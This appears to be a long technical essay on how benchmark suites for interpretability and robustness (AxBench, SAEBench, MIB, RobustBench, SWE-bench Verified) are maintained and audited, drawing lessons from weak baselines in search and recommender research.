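| RobustBench | Last code change on 31 March 2025, as of September 2025 | 76 models in its main CIFAR-10 list | The organisers |

AxBench's steering leaderboard gained one method between November 2025 and April 2026, and that method has a score for only one of the four settings. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, the page that hosts both of AxBench's leaderboards, describes the steering score as a win rate, which can't be right because prompting scores above 1 in two settings.

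Maintainers also added some results to the page without the matching baseline. The page gives scores for filtered SAEs from the later rerun by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, but only the original scores for unfiltered SAEs. A reader comparing them will credit filtering with a gain of 0.330 at layer 31, when the gain within the rerun was 0.083.

Wu and colleagues have published no numbered releases of the AxBench code, so "we used AxBench" doesn't identify the version. Authors should give the commit hash, which identifies the exact code they ran.

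SAEBench is the best example of versioning among these suites. Karvonen and colleagues published a beta in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025. In between, they standardised the training settings, added the RAVEL metric and Matryoshka SAEs, and replaced the smaller test model, Pythia-70M, with Pythia-160M. They also changed how they trained ReLU SAEs, which reversed the beta's finding on feature absorption. They kept the old results in the online browser as a separate release and left the old announcement below the new one, so someone who reads a paper that cites the beta can find out what changed instead of assuming the paper is wrong.

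Mueller and colleagues propose MIB as a "stable standard". Fixed data and input pairs help keep it stable, but stability can also leave old baselines in place. The shared task appears to have reused the original MIB scores.

Information on funding is incomplete. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge a grant from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and did the work in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Arad and colleagues list the Azrieli Foundation, Open Philanthropy, a Google award and the European Union as supporters of the MIB shared task. These acknowledgements cover the research and don't mention money for reruns in later years. The public instructions for AxBench and RobustBench don't mention funding. Builders of a new suite should probably include maintenance in the original grant budget, since funders are unlikely to be interested in paying to rerun old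 baselines.

### How RobustBench handles stronger attacks

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image so that a classifier gets it wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of images the classifier gets right under any change up to a set size. Nobody can compute this exactly for large models, so researchers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. A weak attack misses some changes that would have worked, which makes the classifier seem more robust than it is.

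A classifier's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. In an example from RobustBench's instructions, one classifier has a robust accuracy of 58% under a simple attack and 52% under a stronger combination of attacks, measured on 50 images. The gap could be much larger for results reported in papers. An early copy of the RobustBench website lists two defences, published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020, with robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%. An ordinary classifier with no defence, included as a control, gets 0%.

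Croce and colleagues deal with this in several steps:

1. They run the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every submitted classifier. Each attack runs only on images that the earlier ones failed to break. It needs no tuning, so nobody can weaken it by choosing bad settings.
2. They run this test themselves instead of accepting the authors' numbers.
3. The software raises a flag when its result may be unreliable, and the organisers then try attacks designed for that particular defence.
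4. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed classifier. The leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved beside the AutoAttack score.
5. They promise to replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently does better at a similar cost.

Readers get one column for fair comparisons and another for the best current estimate. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries shown in the paper, the two columns differ by at most 0.06 points.

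The organisers also collect the classifiers, most of which are public. This lets them correct the scores, which they couldn't do if they had only the scores themselves. In May 2022 the team found that its code had been resizing and cropping some ImageNet test images unnecessarily. After they fixed the code, the top two entries in the affected ranking swapped places.

Croce and colleagues exclude defences that use randomness, give attackers no useful gradient, or run an optimisation while classifying, because no standard attack tests these reliably. They acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard. Developers can also overfit to a fixed set of attacks, so Croce and colleagues ask outsiders for attacks designed for individual defences.

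Updates have also slowed. In late summer 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the last code change as 31 March 2025. In May 2026, the newest classifiers in the main list were from 2024. Croce and colleagues may have had fewer submissions, but the leaderboard is no longer a reliable guide to the newest defences.

Unlearning suites could copy this approach almost directly. A standard set of relearning attacks would take the place of AutoAttack, and a second column would show the most knowledge anyone has recovered from each model. OpenUnlearning has already released hundreds of models that researchers can run new attacks on.

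### What an audit can reveal

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and keeping the good ones. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the evidence for this decision.

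The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). Some tests required details that weren't in the problem, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that weren't requested.

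These 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9%, less than three points below that limit. Scoring above 83.6% would require solving some of the problems with broken tests, which is much easier for a model that has seen the answers. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

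The audit covered only problems that a model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers, but it can't find tests that accept wrong ones. An audit of AxBench should therefore include a sample of high-scoring answers as well as answers that scored zero.

At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, although it had found milder signs of the same exposure there. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still describes the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". According to the page, Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 problems and substantially upgraded the software around the models in February 2026. The upgrade could explain a rise in Epoch's scores after that date.

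### A maintainer's schedule

The intervals below are a judgement, and a suite with few entries could use longer ones.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone submits a new method | Rerun the strongest baseline and one control with it, using the same judge |
| Every six months | Rerun every baseline on a fixed sample of concepts or questions, and rerun the full suite if scores have moved by more than chance |
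| Once a year | Test the main methods on a current open model; check some high and low scores by hand |
| An independent group shows that a simple method beats the suite's best baseline | Add the method and run it on every task, with the same tuning budget as the others |
| A company announces the shutdown of the judge | Score the saved answers with both judges before the date |
| A task no longer separates good methods | Retire the task |

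For AxBench, a sample of 100 concepts would be enough for the six-monthly check. Steering scores in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* have standard deviations of up to about 0.38, so the standard error would be about 0.04. A change in the judge that shifted scores by 0.15 would be obvious, but a shift of 0.03 would not. Using the same concepts every time makes the check more sensitive.

Saving the answers makes it much easier to change the judge, because nobody has to steer the model again. But the best steering strengths may differ under the new judge, so they have to be chosen again. For one steering method in one AxBench setting, the judge must rate 35,000 answers to choose the strengths and 2,500 to score the method. At three ratings per answer, that is 112,500 ratings.

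To keep old scores comparable, maintainers should label every score with the suite version, the dated version of the judge, and the run date. When they change the suite, they should run several methods under both versions, including at least one strong and one weak method, and publish both sets of results. If all the scores move by about the same amount, readers can roughly compare old and new papers. Otherwise, they can compare only methods tested under the same version.

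Organisers can retire individual tasks without retiring the whole suite. On MIB's names and arithmetic tasks, for example, the better baselines' CMD scores have almost no room to improve. The organisers could drop these tasks from the ranking and keep them as a quick check for bugs. They should retire a whole suite when most of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test, when models have seen the answers, or when nobody is willing to run it. Its data and scores should stay online, with the date and reason for retirement at the top of the page, because people will keep finding old papers that cite them.

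## What shared baselines did in search and recommender research

AxBench, SAEBench and MIB all appeared in 2025, so it is too early to see what happens when a field uses them for ten or twenty years. Search and recommender research are older fields where the effects of reusing the same test data for that long can be seen. Search research, also called information retrieval, studies how to rank documents for a query so that the useful ones come first. Recommender research studies how to predict which films, songs or products people will like from what they and others chose before. Both fields had public test data and simple methods that anyone could run, but later audits in both found that many published gains depended on weak baselines.

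### How search researchers score a ranking

Much of the public test data for search comes from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, where each year teams run their systems on a shared set of documents and queries. Human assessors then judge which documents are relevant to each query. Researchers can reuse those judgements for decades to score new systems.

The usual score is average precision (AP). If a query has $R$ relevant documents, then

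$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{document } k \text{ is relevant}} \frac{\text{relevant documents in the top } k}{k}$$

If a query has two relevant documents and a system ranks them first and fourth, its average precision (AP) is $(1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75$. Papers report the mean over all queries.

The standard keyword baseline is BM25. It scores a document by adding up a term for each query word $t$:

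$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1\,(1 - b + b\,L/\bar L)}$$

Here $f$ is the number of times the word appears in the document, $L$ is the document's length, $\bar L$ is the average length, and IDF gives rare words more weight. The setting $k_1$ controls how much repeated words count, and $b$ controls the penalty for long documents. RM3 extends a method like BM25 by treating the top few results as relevant, adding their most characteristic words to the query and searching again. A search for "wildlife extinction" might then also look for "species" and "endangered".

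### Gains that didn't add up

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected the scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported on TREC data since 1998. Dozens of papers claimed improvements, often statistically significant ones, but there was little sign that search had got better. Many baselines scored below the median of the systems originally entered at TREC, and only a handful of new methods beat the best original entry.

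*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a shorter workshop paper by the same group, reports that the 108 papers in the survey used 83 different test collections, because authors kept taking subsets and combinations of 11 basic ones. That made it hard to compare papers. On one much-used collection, a free search engine called Terrier scored 0.248, better than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

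Many small gains can produce no progress if every paper starts from a low baseline. Suppose the best known system scores 0.30. One paper adds synonyms to a system that scores 0.20 and reaches 0.22. Another adds query expansion to the same system and reaches 0.23. Both gains are real, but both techniques find documents that use different words from the query, so combining them might give only 0.23. The 0.30 system might not benefit from either, because it probably finds those documents already.

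In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues tested whether techniques that improve weak search systems also improve strong ones. They applied nine techniques for making search results more varied to 71 systems entered at TREC, and reanalysed another group's experiment on 30 systems for searching short posts. The techniques often improved weak systems significantly, but they almost never improved strong ones and commonly made them significantly worse. Even if a technique improved at least three quarters of the weak systems, an experimenter could conclude only that it probably wouldn't harm a strong one.

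Armstrong and colleagues' own experiment gave a more favorable result, since gains from standard techniques in one search engine added up on average, though not in every case. Their survey also mixed long and short queries. Kharazmi and colleagues point out that the best TREC entries usually used the full description of what the searcher wanted, while many later papers used only its short title. When they compared only short-query results, published methods beat the best TREC score more than once, and on two collections most of them did. So there is solid evidence that researchers used weak baselines, but not that search had stopped improving.

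### Neural rankers against a tuned keyword search

By 2018 many search papers proposed neural networks that rerank the results of a keyword search. For two recent papers, Lin (2018), in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, reran the keyword methods on the same data, a collection of news articles with about 250 queries called Robust04. He tuned these methods by searching 760 combinations of settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3.

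In the first paper, the new method scored 0.2971 and the paper's own RM3 baseline 0.2865. Lin's RM3 scored 0.2973, so the gain disappeared on this measure, although the neural method stayed slightly ahead on precision in the top 20 results. In the second paper, the best neural method scored 0.272, and Lin's RM3 reached 0.299. That paper had compared its method only with versions of BM25, and had called them very strong. (Its main experiments used a different collection.)

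Two examples chosen by a critic prove little about a field, so Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, looked for every paper from 2005 to 2018 in the main venues that reported results on Robust04, and found 109 with usable scores. Lin is a co-author, so this isn't an independent check, but the group published its data. In a third of the papers, the baseline scored below the median TREC entry from 2004. In 60%, even the paper's best result scored below RM3 with default settings. Only six papers beat the best TREC entry, and the highest score was from 2009.

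Some of those papers weren't trying to improve rankings, and the figures include papers from before the 2009 warning. The 18 neural papers are a better test of whether the warning worked, since presumably nearly all of them came later. Eight of the 18 had a baseline below the TREC median.

Yang and colleagues then added five neural models to the tuned RM3 baseline, mixing the two scores:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{neural}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{RM3}}$$

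They repeated this with the data splits of both papers that Lin had criticised:

| System | AP, first paper's splits | AP, second paper's splits |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in the criticised paper | 0.297 | 0.272 |
| Tuned RM3 | 0.299 | 0.303 |
| RM3 and DSSM | 0.299 | 0.303 |
| RM3 and CDSSM | 0.299 | 0.300 |
| RM3 and KNRM | 0.303 | 0.304 |
| RM3 and DUET | 0.302 | 0.305 |
| RM3 and DRMM | 0.313 | 0.315 |

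Only DRMM improved significantly on the baseline. Its original paper had reported a gain from 0.255 to 0.279 over BM25, about twice its gain over tuned RM3. A better keyword search would therefore probably provide part of the original gain. Yang and colleagues note that they tested one toolkit's versions of these models and trained them on little data. Training on search companies' logs of user clicks might give a different result. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that a later study with more models and different code again found that most neural rankers did worse than the keyword baseline.

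A year after his attack, Lin withdrew it in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021). He accepted that models built on BERT, which learns from large amounts of ordinary text before being trained to rank, had produced real gains. His criticism of the older models still stands, because the later replication confirmed it. The strong baseline showed that the older models' gains weren't real, and it presumably made BERT's gains easier to believe.

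### Neural recommenders against simple methods

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) audited recommender research more directly, by trying to rerun it. They found 18 papers at four conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed neural methods for recommending a short list of items. After asking for missing code and data and waiting 30 days, they could reproduce seven of the 18.

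For each of the seven, they kept the original data, evaluation procedure and settings, and added simple baselines. TopPopular recommends the most popular items to everyone. ItemKNN recommends items similar to those the user already liked, where two items are similar if the same people chose them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\|r_i\|\,\|r_j\| + h}$$

The vector $r_i$ records which users chose item $i$, and $h$ is a setting called the shrink term. If one person chose two obscure films and nobody else chose either, the films' similarity with $h = 0$ is 1, the maximum. Two popular films with 100 viewers each, 80 of them shared, have a similarity of only 0.8. With $h = 10$, the obscure pair falls to $1/11 \approx 0.09$ and the popular pair only to $80/110 \approx 0.73$. One of the seven papers left out the shrink term, so its baseline had a known weakness.

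Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues gave each baseline 35 tuning trials. These are results for five of the neural methods, where higher is better:

| Neural method | Data and measure | Neural method's score | TopPopular | Best neighbour or graph method | SLIM (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | Epinions, hit rate in the top 5 | 0.420 | 0.543 | 0.382 | not listed |
| MCRec | MovieLens 100K, precision in the top 10 | 0.308 | 0.191 | 0.333 | not listed |
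| NeuMF | Pinterest, hit rate in the top 10 | 0.872 | 0.274 | 0.874 | not listed |
| NeuMF | MovieLens 1M, hit rate in the top 10 | 0.712 | 0.453 | 0.672 | 0.716 |
| SpectralCF | MovieLens 1M, recall in the top 20 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.291 | not listed |
| Mult-VAE | Netflix, recall in the top 20 | 0.263 | 0.078 | 0.220 | 0.255 |

Mult-VAE was the only one of the seven to beat the simple baselines throughout, but its lead over SLIM, a linear method from 2011, varied by measure and was almost zero on the one that both methods had been tuned for.

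SpectralCF is a good example of why rerunning methods is worthwhile. On the data split its inventors published, its recall was 50% higher than the best baseline's. But the test portion of that split contained far more of the popular items than a random split would. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits and tuned SpectralCF for them, it did no better than recommending popular items to everyone. They asked its inventors about the split and got no explanation. The published code for two other papers used test-set results to determine how long to train the method.

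A follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), extended the audit to 12 reproducible methods and reported that simple methods could beat 11 of them. Neither study covers the methods nobody could reproduce, and there is no obvious reason to expect those to be better.

The first study also describes how later papers adopt a weak baseline. NeuMF became a standard competitor for new neural methods, so a method could beat it and appear to be progress while still losing to ItemKNN. Comparing results across papers could not reveal the problem, because authors used more than 20 public datasets and most of these appeared in only one or two papers. The 2017 survey *Deep Learning based Recommender System* had already described the choice of baselines and datasets in most papers as seemingly arbitrary and called for a hidden test set.

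### When everyone agrees on the test and the baseline is still wrong

Researchers had an agreed way of using MovieLens 10M, a set of ten million film ratings. They trained on a random 90% of the ratings, predicted the rest and reported the root mean square error (RMSE), where lower is better. Although papers routinely gave standard deviations and tuned their settings, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) showed in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that the baselines were badly wrong.

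The baseline in question is matrix factorisation, which gives each user and each film a short vector and predicts a rating mainly from the product of the two. Rendle and colleagues ran it again with care:

| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Bayesian matrix factorisation, as other papers had reported it | 0.8197 |
| Best new method of 2013 | 0.7815 |
| Best new method of 2017 | 0.7634 |
| Ordinary matrix factorisation, rerun | 0.7720 |
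| Bayesian matrix factorisation, rerun | 0.7633 |
| The same with viewing dates and viewing histories added | 0.7485 |

Rerunning the Bayesian baseline lowered its error by 0.056. Four years of new methods had lowered the best score by 0.018. The rerun baseline only tied with the best new method, but the additions in the last row were about ten years old and gave a clear lead. (Those scores depend partly on knowing which films a user had rated in the test set, though not the ratings. Rendle and colleagues say that the results are slightly worse without this.)

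Statistical tests couldn't have detected the error. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, less than a hundredth of the improvement from setting it up properly. A standard deviation measures how much a score varies within one set-up, so it can be tiny even when the set-up is bad. For the same reason, running a steering method with more seeds can't show whether the methods it is compared with had good settings.

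Rendle and colleagues were unusually well placed to get good results. Rendle wrote the software they used, and Koren invented some of the models during the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest that ran from 2006 to 2009. Their expertise arguably makes the comparison unfair to the newer methods, which they accept might also improve with more tuning. But it also strengthens their main point, because a competent author running someone else's method doesn't know which details matter, such as how to initialise it or whether to shuffle the data, and a search over settings won't include a setting the author hasn't thought of.

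The Netflix Prize had the same kind of data as MovieLens 10M and produced reliable baselines. A famous early version of matrix factorisation scored 0.93, and later teams got the basic model down to about 0.90 on a slightly easier test set. After allowing for the easier test, the improvement was about 0.025, more than twice what the leading teams gained overall between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Contestants worked on old methods because only the score mattered. Researchers using MovieLens 10M were rewarded for publishing, and a paper that only reports running an old method properly is hard to publish.

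Rendle and colleagues would discourage authors from running as many baselines as possible and have them compare with scores from baselines that a community has tuned on a standard benchmark, which seems to contradict the usual advice to rerun baselines. This makes sense for MovieLens, because the same predictions always get the same RMSE, but it would be risky for AxBench, where a copied score also depends on the version of the judge.

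### What researchers built in response

Armstrong and colleagues set up EvaluatIR, an online database where researchers could upload results and compare them with everyone else's, but it never caught on. They had expected some resistance because few new methods could compete with established systems, and reviewers might reject papers that showed this. Lin argues that EvaluatIR also failed because it stored results but not the code that produced them. He proposed a leaderboard that runs submitted code on hidden test data, as MIB's organisers now do for circuits.

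Software for running baselines did better. Anserini, which Lin's group develops, packages BM25 and RM3 on top of Lucene, the open-source search library used by Wikimedia and many companies. Researchers can get a reasonable untuned result by copying a few commands, and the package includes tuning scripts. BEIR, released in 2021, combines many existing datasets to test rankers on kinds of text they weren't trained on, and its baselines include BM25. RecBole and Elliot let recommender researchers run many published methods with the same procedure for splitting data, tuning and scoring.

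These toolkits make a decent baseline easy to run, but they also make it easy to stop at the default settings. In 2019 even the defaults were an improvement for search, since RM3 with Anserini's defaults beat the best result in most of the papers that Yang and colleagues collected. But the second paper that Lin criticised used an off-the-shelf BM25 that scored 0.238, while his tuned version scored 0.253. Lin also notes that programs called BM25 differ in how they split and simplify words, so two "BM25" rows may not describe the same method. The paper that introduced MCRec took the settings for two of its baselines from earlier work instead of tuning them on its own data. A toolkit can't keep researchers from relying on untuned baselines unless it labels default scores as untuned and makes tuning nearly as easy as running the default.

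Better information was slow to change behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues' paper had more than 130 citations by October 2018 and had inspired workshops, but Kharazmi and colleagues found in 2016 that strong baselines were still uncommon. Lin's explanation is that researchers are rewarded for publications, and anyone who adopts a higher standard alone publishes less for the same work. He therefore wanted conference organisers to impose the standard on everyone, by saying in the call for papers that simple keyword matching doesn't count as a competitive baseline and by asking reviewers about the comparisons.

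Keyword search is also still a useful check on neural rankers. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) studied Touché 2020, the part of BEIR where systems have to find arguments on a disputed question and where neural rankers had done unusually badly. Cleaning the data and filling in missing relevance judgements raised the neural models' scores by up to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, so flaws in the data had caused part of their poor performance. BM25, the keyword-search baseline, still beat them.

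### How far the comparison with interpretability goes

The conditions that produced weak baselines in search and recommender research also exist in interpretability. Researchers share data and models, such as Gemma 2 and its public SAEs. Simple baselines such as DiffMean and prompting take little compute, and a paper that proposes a method is easier to publish if the method outperforms the baselines. Interpretability authors probably don't tune competing methods more carefully than recommender researchers did.

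Search and interpretability differ mainly in their measurements. Search researchers mostly agree that a good system puts relevant documents first, and they score it against fixed human judgements. When a neural ranker lost to RM3, its developers couldn't easily reply that average precision was the wrong measure. In interpretability that reply is often reasonable. CPR and CMD rank the same circuit methods differently, and Chanin advises against using two of SAEBench's eight metrics. A win on a doubtful metric is weaker evidence than RM3's win on Robust04, whether the winning method is simple or complicated.

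This difference shouldn't be overstated, because the relevance judgements for Touché 2020 had large gaps and recommender researchers picked measures and list lengths with little explanation. Interpretability is probably closer to recommender research than to search, since its researchers also choose among many models, layers, concepts and metrics. Because of such choices, the recommender audits had to rerun old code, whereas Yang and colleagues could collect published scores. An auditor of steering papers would probably have to rerun code too.

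Baselines in search and interpretability also do different jobs. BM25 can replace a neural ranker because both produce a ranked list. A prompt can replace a steering vector for someone who wants to control a model, but not for someone who wants to know how the model works. BERT's success also gives limited reason to expect that methods that currently lose to baselines, such as SAEs, will eventually win, because the rankers that beat the baselines were new models trained differently, and most of the old ones kept losing.

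Rendle and colleagues' contrast between MovieLens and the Netflix Prize probably offers the most useful lesson in this history for someone building a suite, which is that a baseline becomes reliable when people are rewarded for improving it. AxBench's prompting score hasn't changed since the original paper, presumably because writing better prompts doesn't earn anyone a publication. A leaderboard could give separate credit to whoever improves an existing baseline under the suite's normal rules, and a workshop could accept short papers about these improvements.

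## Finding out whether the suites changed what gets published

In search and recommender research, many authors kept using weak baselines for years after the first audits. AxBench, SAEBench and MIB are less than two years old, but enough papers have come out since to ask whether authors now report the comparisons the suites made easy to run.

### What would count as an answer

The best evidence would come from sampling interpretability papers from before and after early 2025, when the suites appeared, and comparing the share that report a baseline able to refute their main claim. That baseline is prompting for steering papers, a linear probe for papers that use SAE features to detect concepts, a random control for papers claiming that an SAE has found meaningful features, and random circuits for papers about circuits.

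A rise in this share wouldn't show that the suites caused it, because baselines may have improved everywhere. The same count is needed for an area without a suite. Interpretability of image and speech models is a reasonable candidate, since none of the three suites covers such models. If the share rose from 30% to 60% for language models and from 30% to 50% for image models, the suites could explain only about 10 points of the 30-point rise for language models. This comparison could understate the suites' effect, because people who study image models may also have read AxBench.

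Nobody seems to have published such a count, at least as a preprint. The closest is *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey in which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) classified 138 SAE studies. They released a register with a field for what each study compared its method with, but they don't report how many studies had a suitable baseline. They also warn that their counts don't show how common anything is in the field.

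### How many papers a count would need

Suppose the true share rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with average $\bar p$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% level, a researcher needs this many papers from each period:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 30% to 60% requires $(1.379 + 0.565)^2 / 0.09$, or about 42 papers per period. Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% requires about 160.

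Adding the comparison area increases the number of papers needed. If the share there stays at 30%, it takes about 76 papers in each of the four groups, or just over 300 in total, to detect a gain in the suites' area that is 30 percentage points larger. That is a few weeks' work for two people, far less than building a suite would take.

The SAE register has too few early papers, with only 19 of its 138 studies dated 2023 or 2024 and the rest dated 2025 or 2026. Using all 138 would give about a 70% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%. Lamsiyah and colleagues also date each study by its published version, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts as a 2025 paper. A measurement of the suites' effect should instead use the date of the first public version and leave out the first few months of 2025, when authors may have seen the suites too late to change their experiments.

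The papers should come from fixed conferences and search terms rather than from AxBench's citations, because papers that cite AxBench are the most likely to follow its advice. The reference list of *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite for steering methods, would help check whether the search missed many papers, but it reflects one team's choices. Counting by half-year from 2023 would show whether the share jumped in 2025 or was already climbing.

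People may disagree about how to code the papers. In a paper also called *Position*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) audited whether interpretability papers that make causal claims state the assumptions behind them. Two people coded the titles and abstracts of the same 30 papers using the same rules, and agreed on 57% to 80% of the papers, depending on the question. The number of papers coded as treating a good validation score as proof of a causal claim was 19 when disagreements were settled strictly and 26 when they were settled leniently. That 23-point difference is nearly as large as the rise a baseline count would be meant to detect.

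Whether a results table has a row for prompting is a simpler question, so coders should agree more often. But errors would still matter. If coders got 10% of papers wrong in each direction, true shares of 30% and 60% would look like 34% and 58%, and the sample needed would grow from 42 papers per period to 67. These rules would keep errors down:

- Coders read the results and appendices, because abstracts often leave out baselines.
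- A baseline counts only if the authors score it on the same task and measure as their own method.
- Coders record whether the authors ran the baseline or copied its score.
- Coders mark papers by people who built a suite, so that the analysis can leave them out.

### What steering papers did after AxBench

The last rule matters because two of the best-known later papers to use AxBench come from the group that built it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS (reference-free preference steering), which trains on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the target concept and one without. It trains the model to prefer the answer with the concept when the steering vector is active, and the other answer when the vector's direction has been removed. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network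 that takes a description of a concept and produces a steering vector for it, so a new concept needs no training of its own.

Both papers kept prompting in their results. These are their scores on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, with prompting for comparison. The 12B and 27B models belong to Gemma 3, a newer family than AxBench used:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
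|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Steering vector, trained with the ordinary objective | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| HyperSteer, on concepts seen in training | not run | 0.742 | 1.091 | not run | not run | not run |

The third row is the most interesting for suite maintainers. AxBench's supervised steering vector averaged only 0.026. In the later paper, a vector trained with the same objective averages 0.650 over the same four settings, more than ReFT-r1's original 0.543. Wu, Yu and colleagues varied the steering strength during training and ran 72 tuning trials for each combination of method and objective. They improved a baseline by a factor of 25 while trying to beat it, which a suite should encourage. But they copied the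 scores for ReFT-r1, DiffMean and SAEs from the AxBench paper, so those methods didn't get the same tuning.

Sun and colleagues also took their baselines from AxBench. They describe HyperSteer as on par with prompting in their abstract, but as slightly behind it in their results section. The gap between the two methods depends on the concepts. On 500 concepts absent from training, HyperSteer scored 0.608 on the 2B model and 0.934 on the 9B model, against 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. Readers can see this only because the paper reports prompting scores for both the training concepts and the held-out ones.

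Other papers made the same comparison. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* says it follows "the advice of Wu (2025)", presumably AxBench's lead author, to always use prompting as a baseline. This is the clearest sign that the people behind a suite changed someone else's practice. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains its interventions to imitate the effect of a prompt. In one of its experiments, the best version steers at every layer and beats prompting on all three models. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) compares steering with prompting on its own summarisation tasks. Steering gave stronger control on smaller models, and the two were about equal on larger ones.

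But some authors adopted AxBench's scoring without its most important baseline, prompting. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses AxBench's three ratings to test whether a model can write for six levels of learning, from remembering to creating. Its main text reports the highest score for its method on five of the six levels, but compares it only with two other steering methods. On one level the lead is only 0.010 (1.399 against 1.389). This comparison shows that the method is slightly better than its closest relative, but not whether a teacher should simply ask for the right level in the prompt.

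*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also leaves prompting out of the baselines it lists for its 11 tasks, although it includes LoRA and a version of ReFT. Even newer benchmarks don't always include prompting. In February 2025, *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared four steering methods. A year later, the main steering comparison in *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark meant to reflect deployment conditions, included an unsteered model and four steering methods, three of which the earlier paper also compared.

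These examples are too few to give a percentage, and the sample is biased because they were easy to find through AxBench. They do show that prompting became a common comparison, but not a required one.

### Papers written in reply

A paper that wouldn't exist without the suite is a stronger sign of influence. Jørgensen and Hansen call their retest of SAEs a "partial rebuttal" of AxBench, and their title reverses AxBench's to state that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The paper's claim is narrower, since its SAEs remain behind prompting. Without AxBench, they could have compared their features only with the usual automatic labels and reported a large improvement.

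SAEBench, by contrast, drew criticism of its metrics. Korznikov and colleagues raised the question of random baselines in the title of their paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They used SAEBench's measures to make their case and offered their partly random SAEs as a protocol for others to reuse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data in response to the noise in existing SAE benchmarks. SAEBench therefore influenced this work partly because it had no random features and no estimate of noise.

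Criticism from outside the suites also led researchers to add controls. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) labels groups of features, tests them by intervening on the model, and compares each group with random features matched in number and spread over layers. The paper presents this control as an answer to Heap and colleagues, who had trained SAEs on random models. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaces its SAE with a random one of the same width and sparsity. The researchers wrote down in advance that they would keep the title only if the real SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 tests. If the random one came within noise on at least 8, they would describe their contribution as a way of weighting rare features. Other researchers should copy this practice, because it's hard to explain away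 a control's result after agreeing on what it would mean.

### Negative results that didn't need a suite

Much of the case against SAEs came from people who weren't using the suites. Heap and colleagues released their paper in January 2025, the same month as AxBench, and Kantamneni and colleagues followed in February with a comparison of SAE probes and ordinary probes. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite two earlier studies, from 2024, that had already found problems. In one, suppressing SAE features gave mixed results for unlearning. In the other, strengthening a refusal feature could harm unrelated abilities.

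In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving basic SAE research a lower priority. It based this decision mainly on its own experiments in detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. Probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes on the activations. Training SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team still expected to use SAEs as one tool among several.

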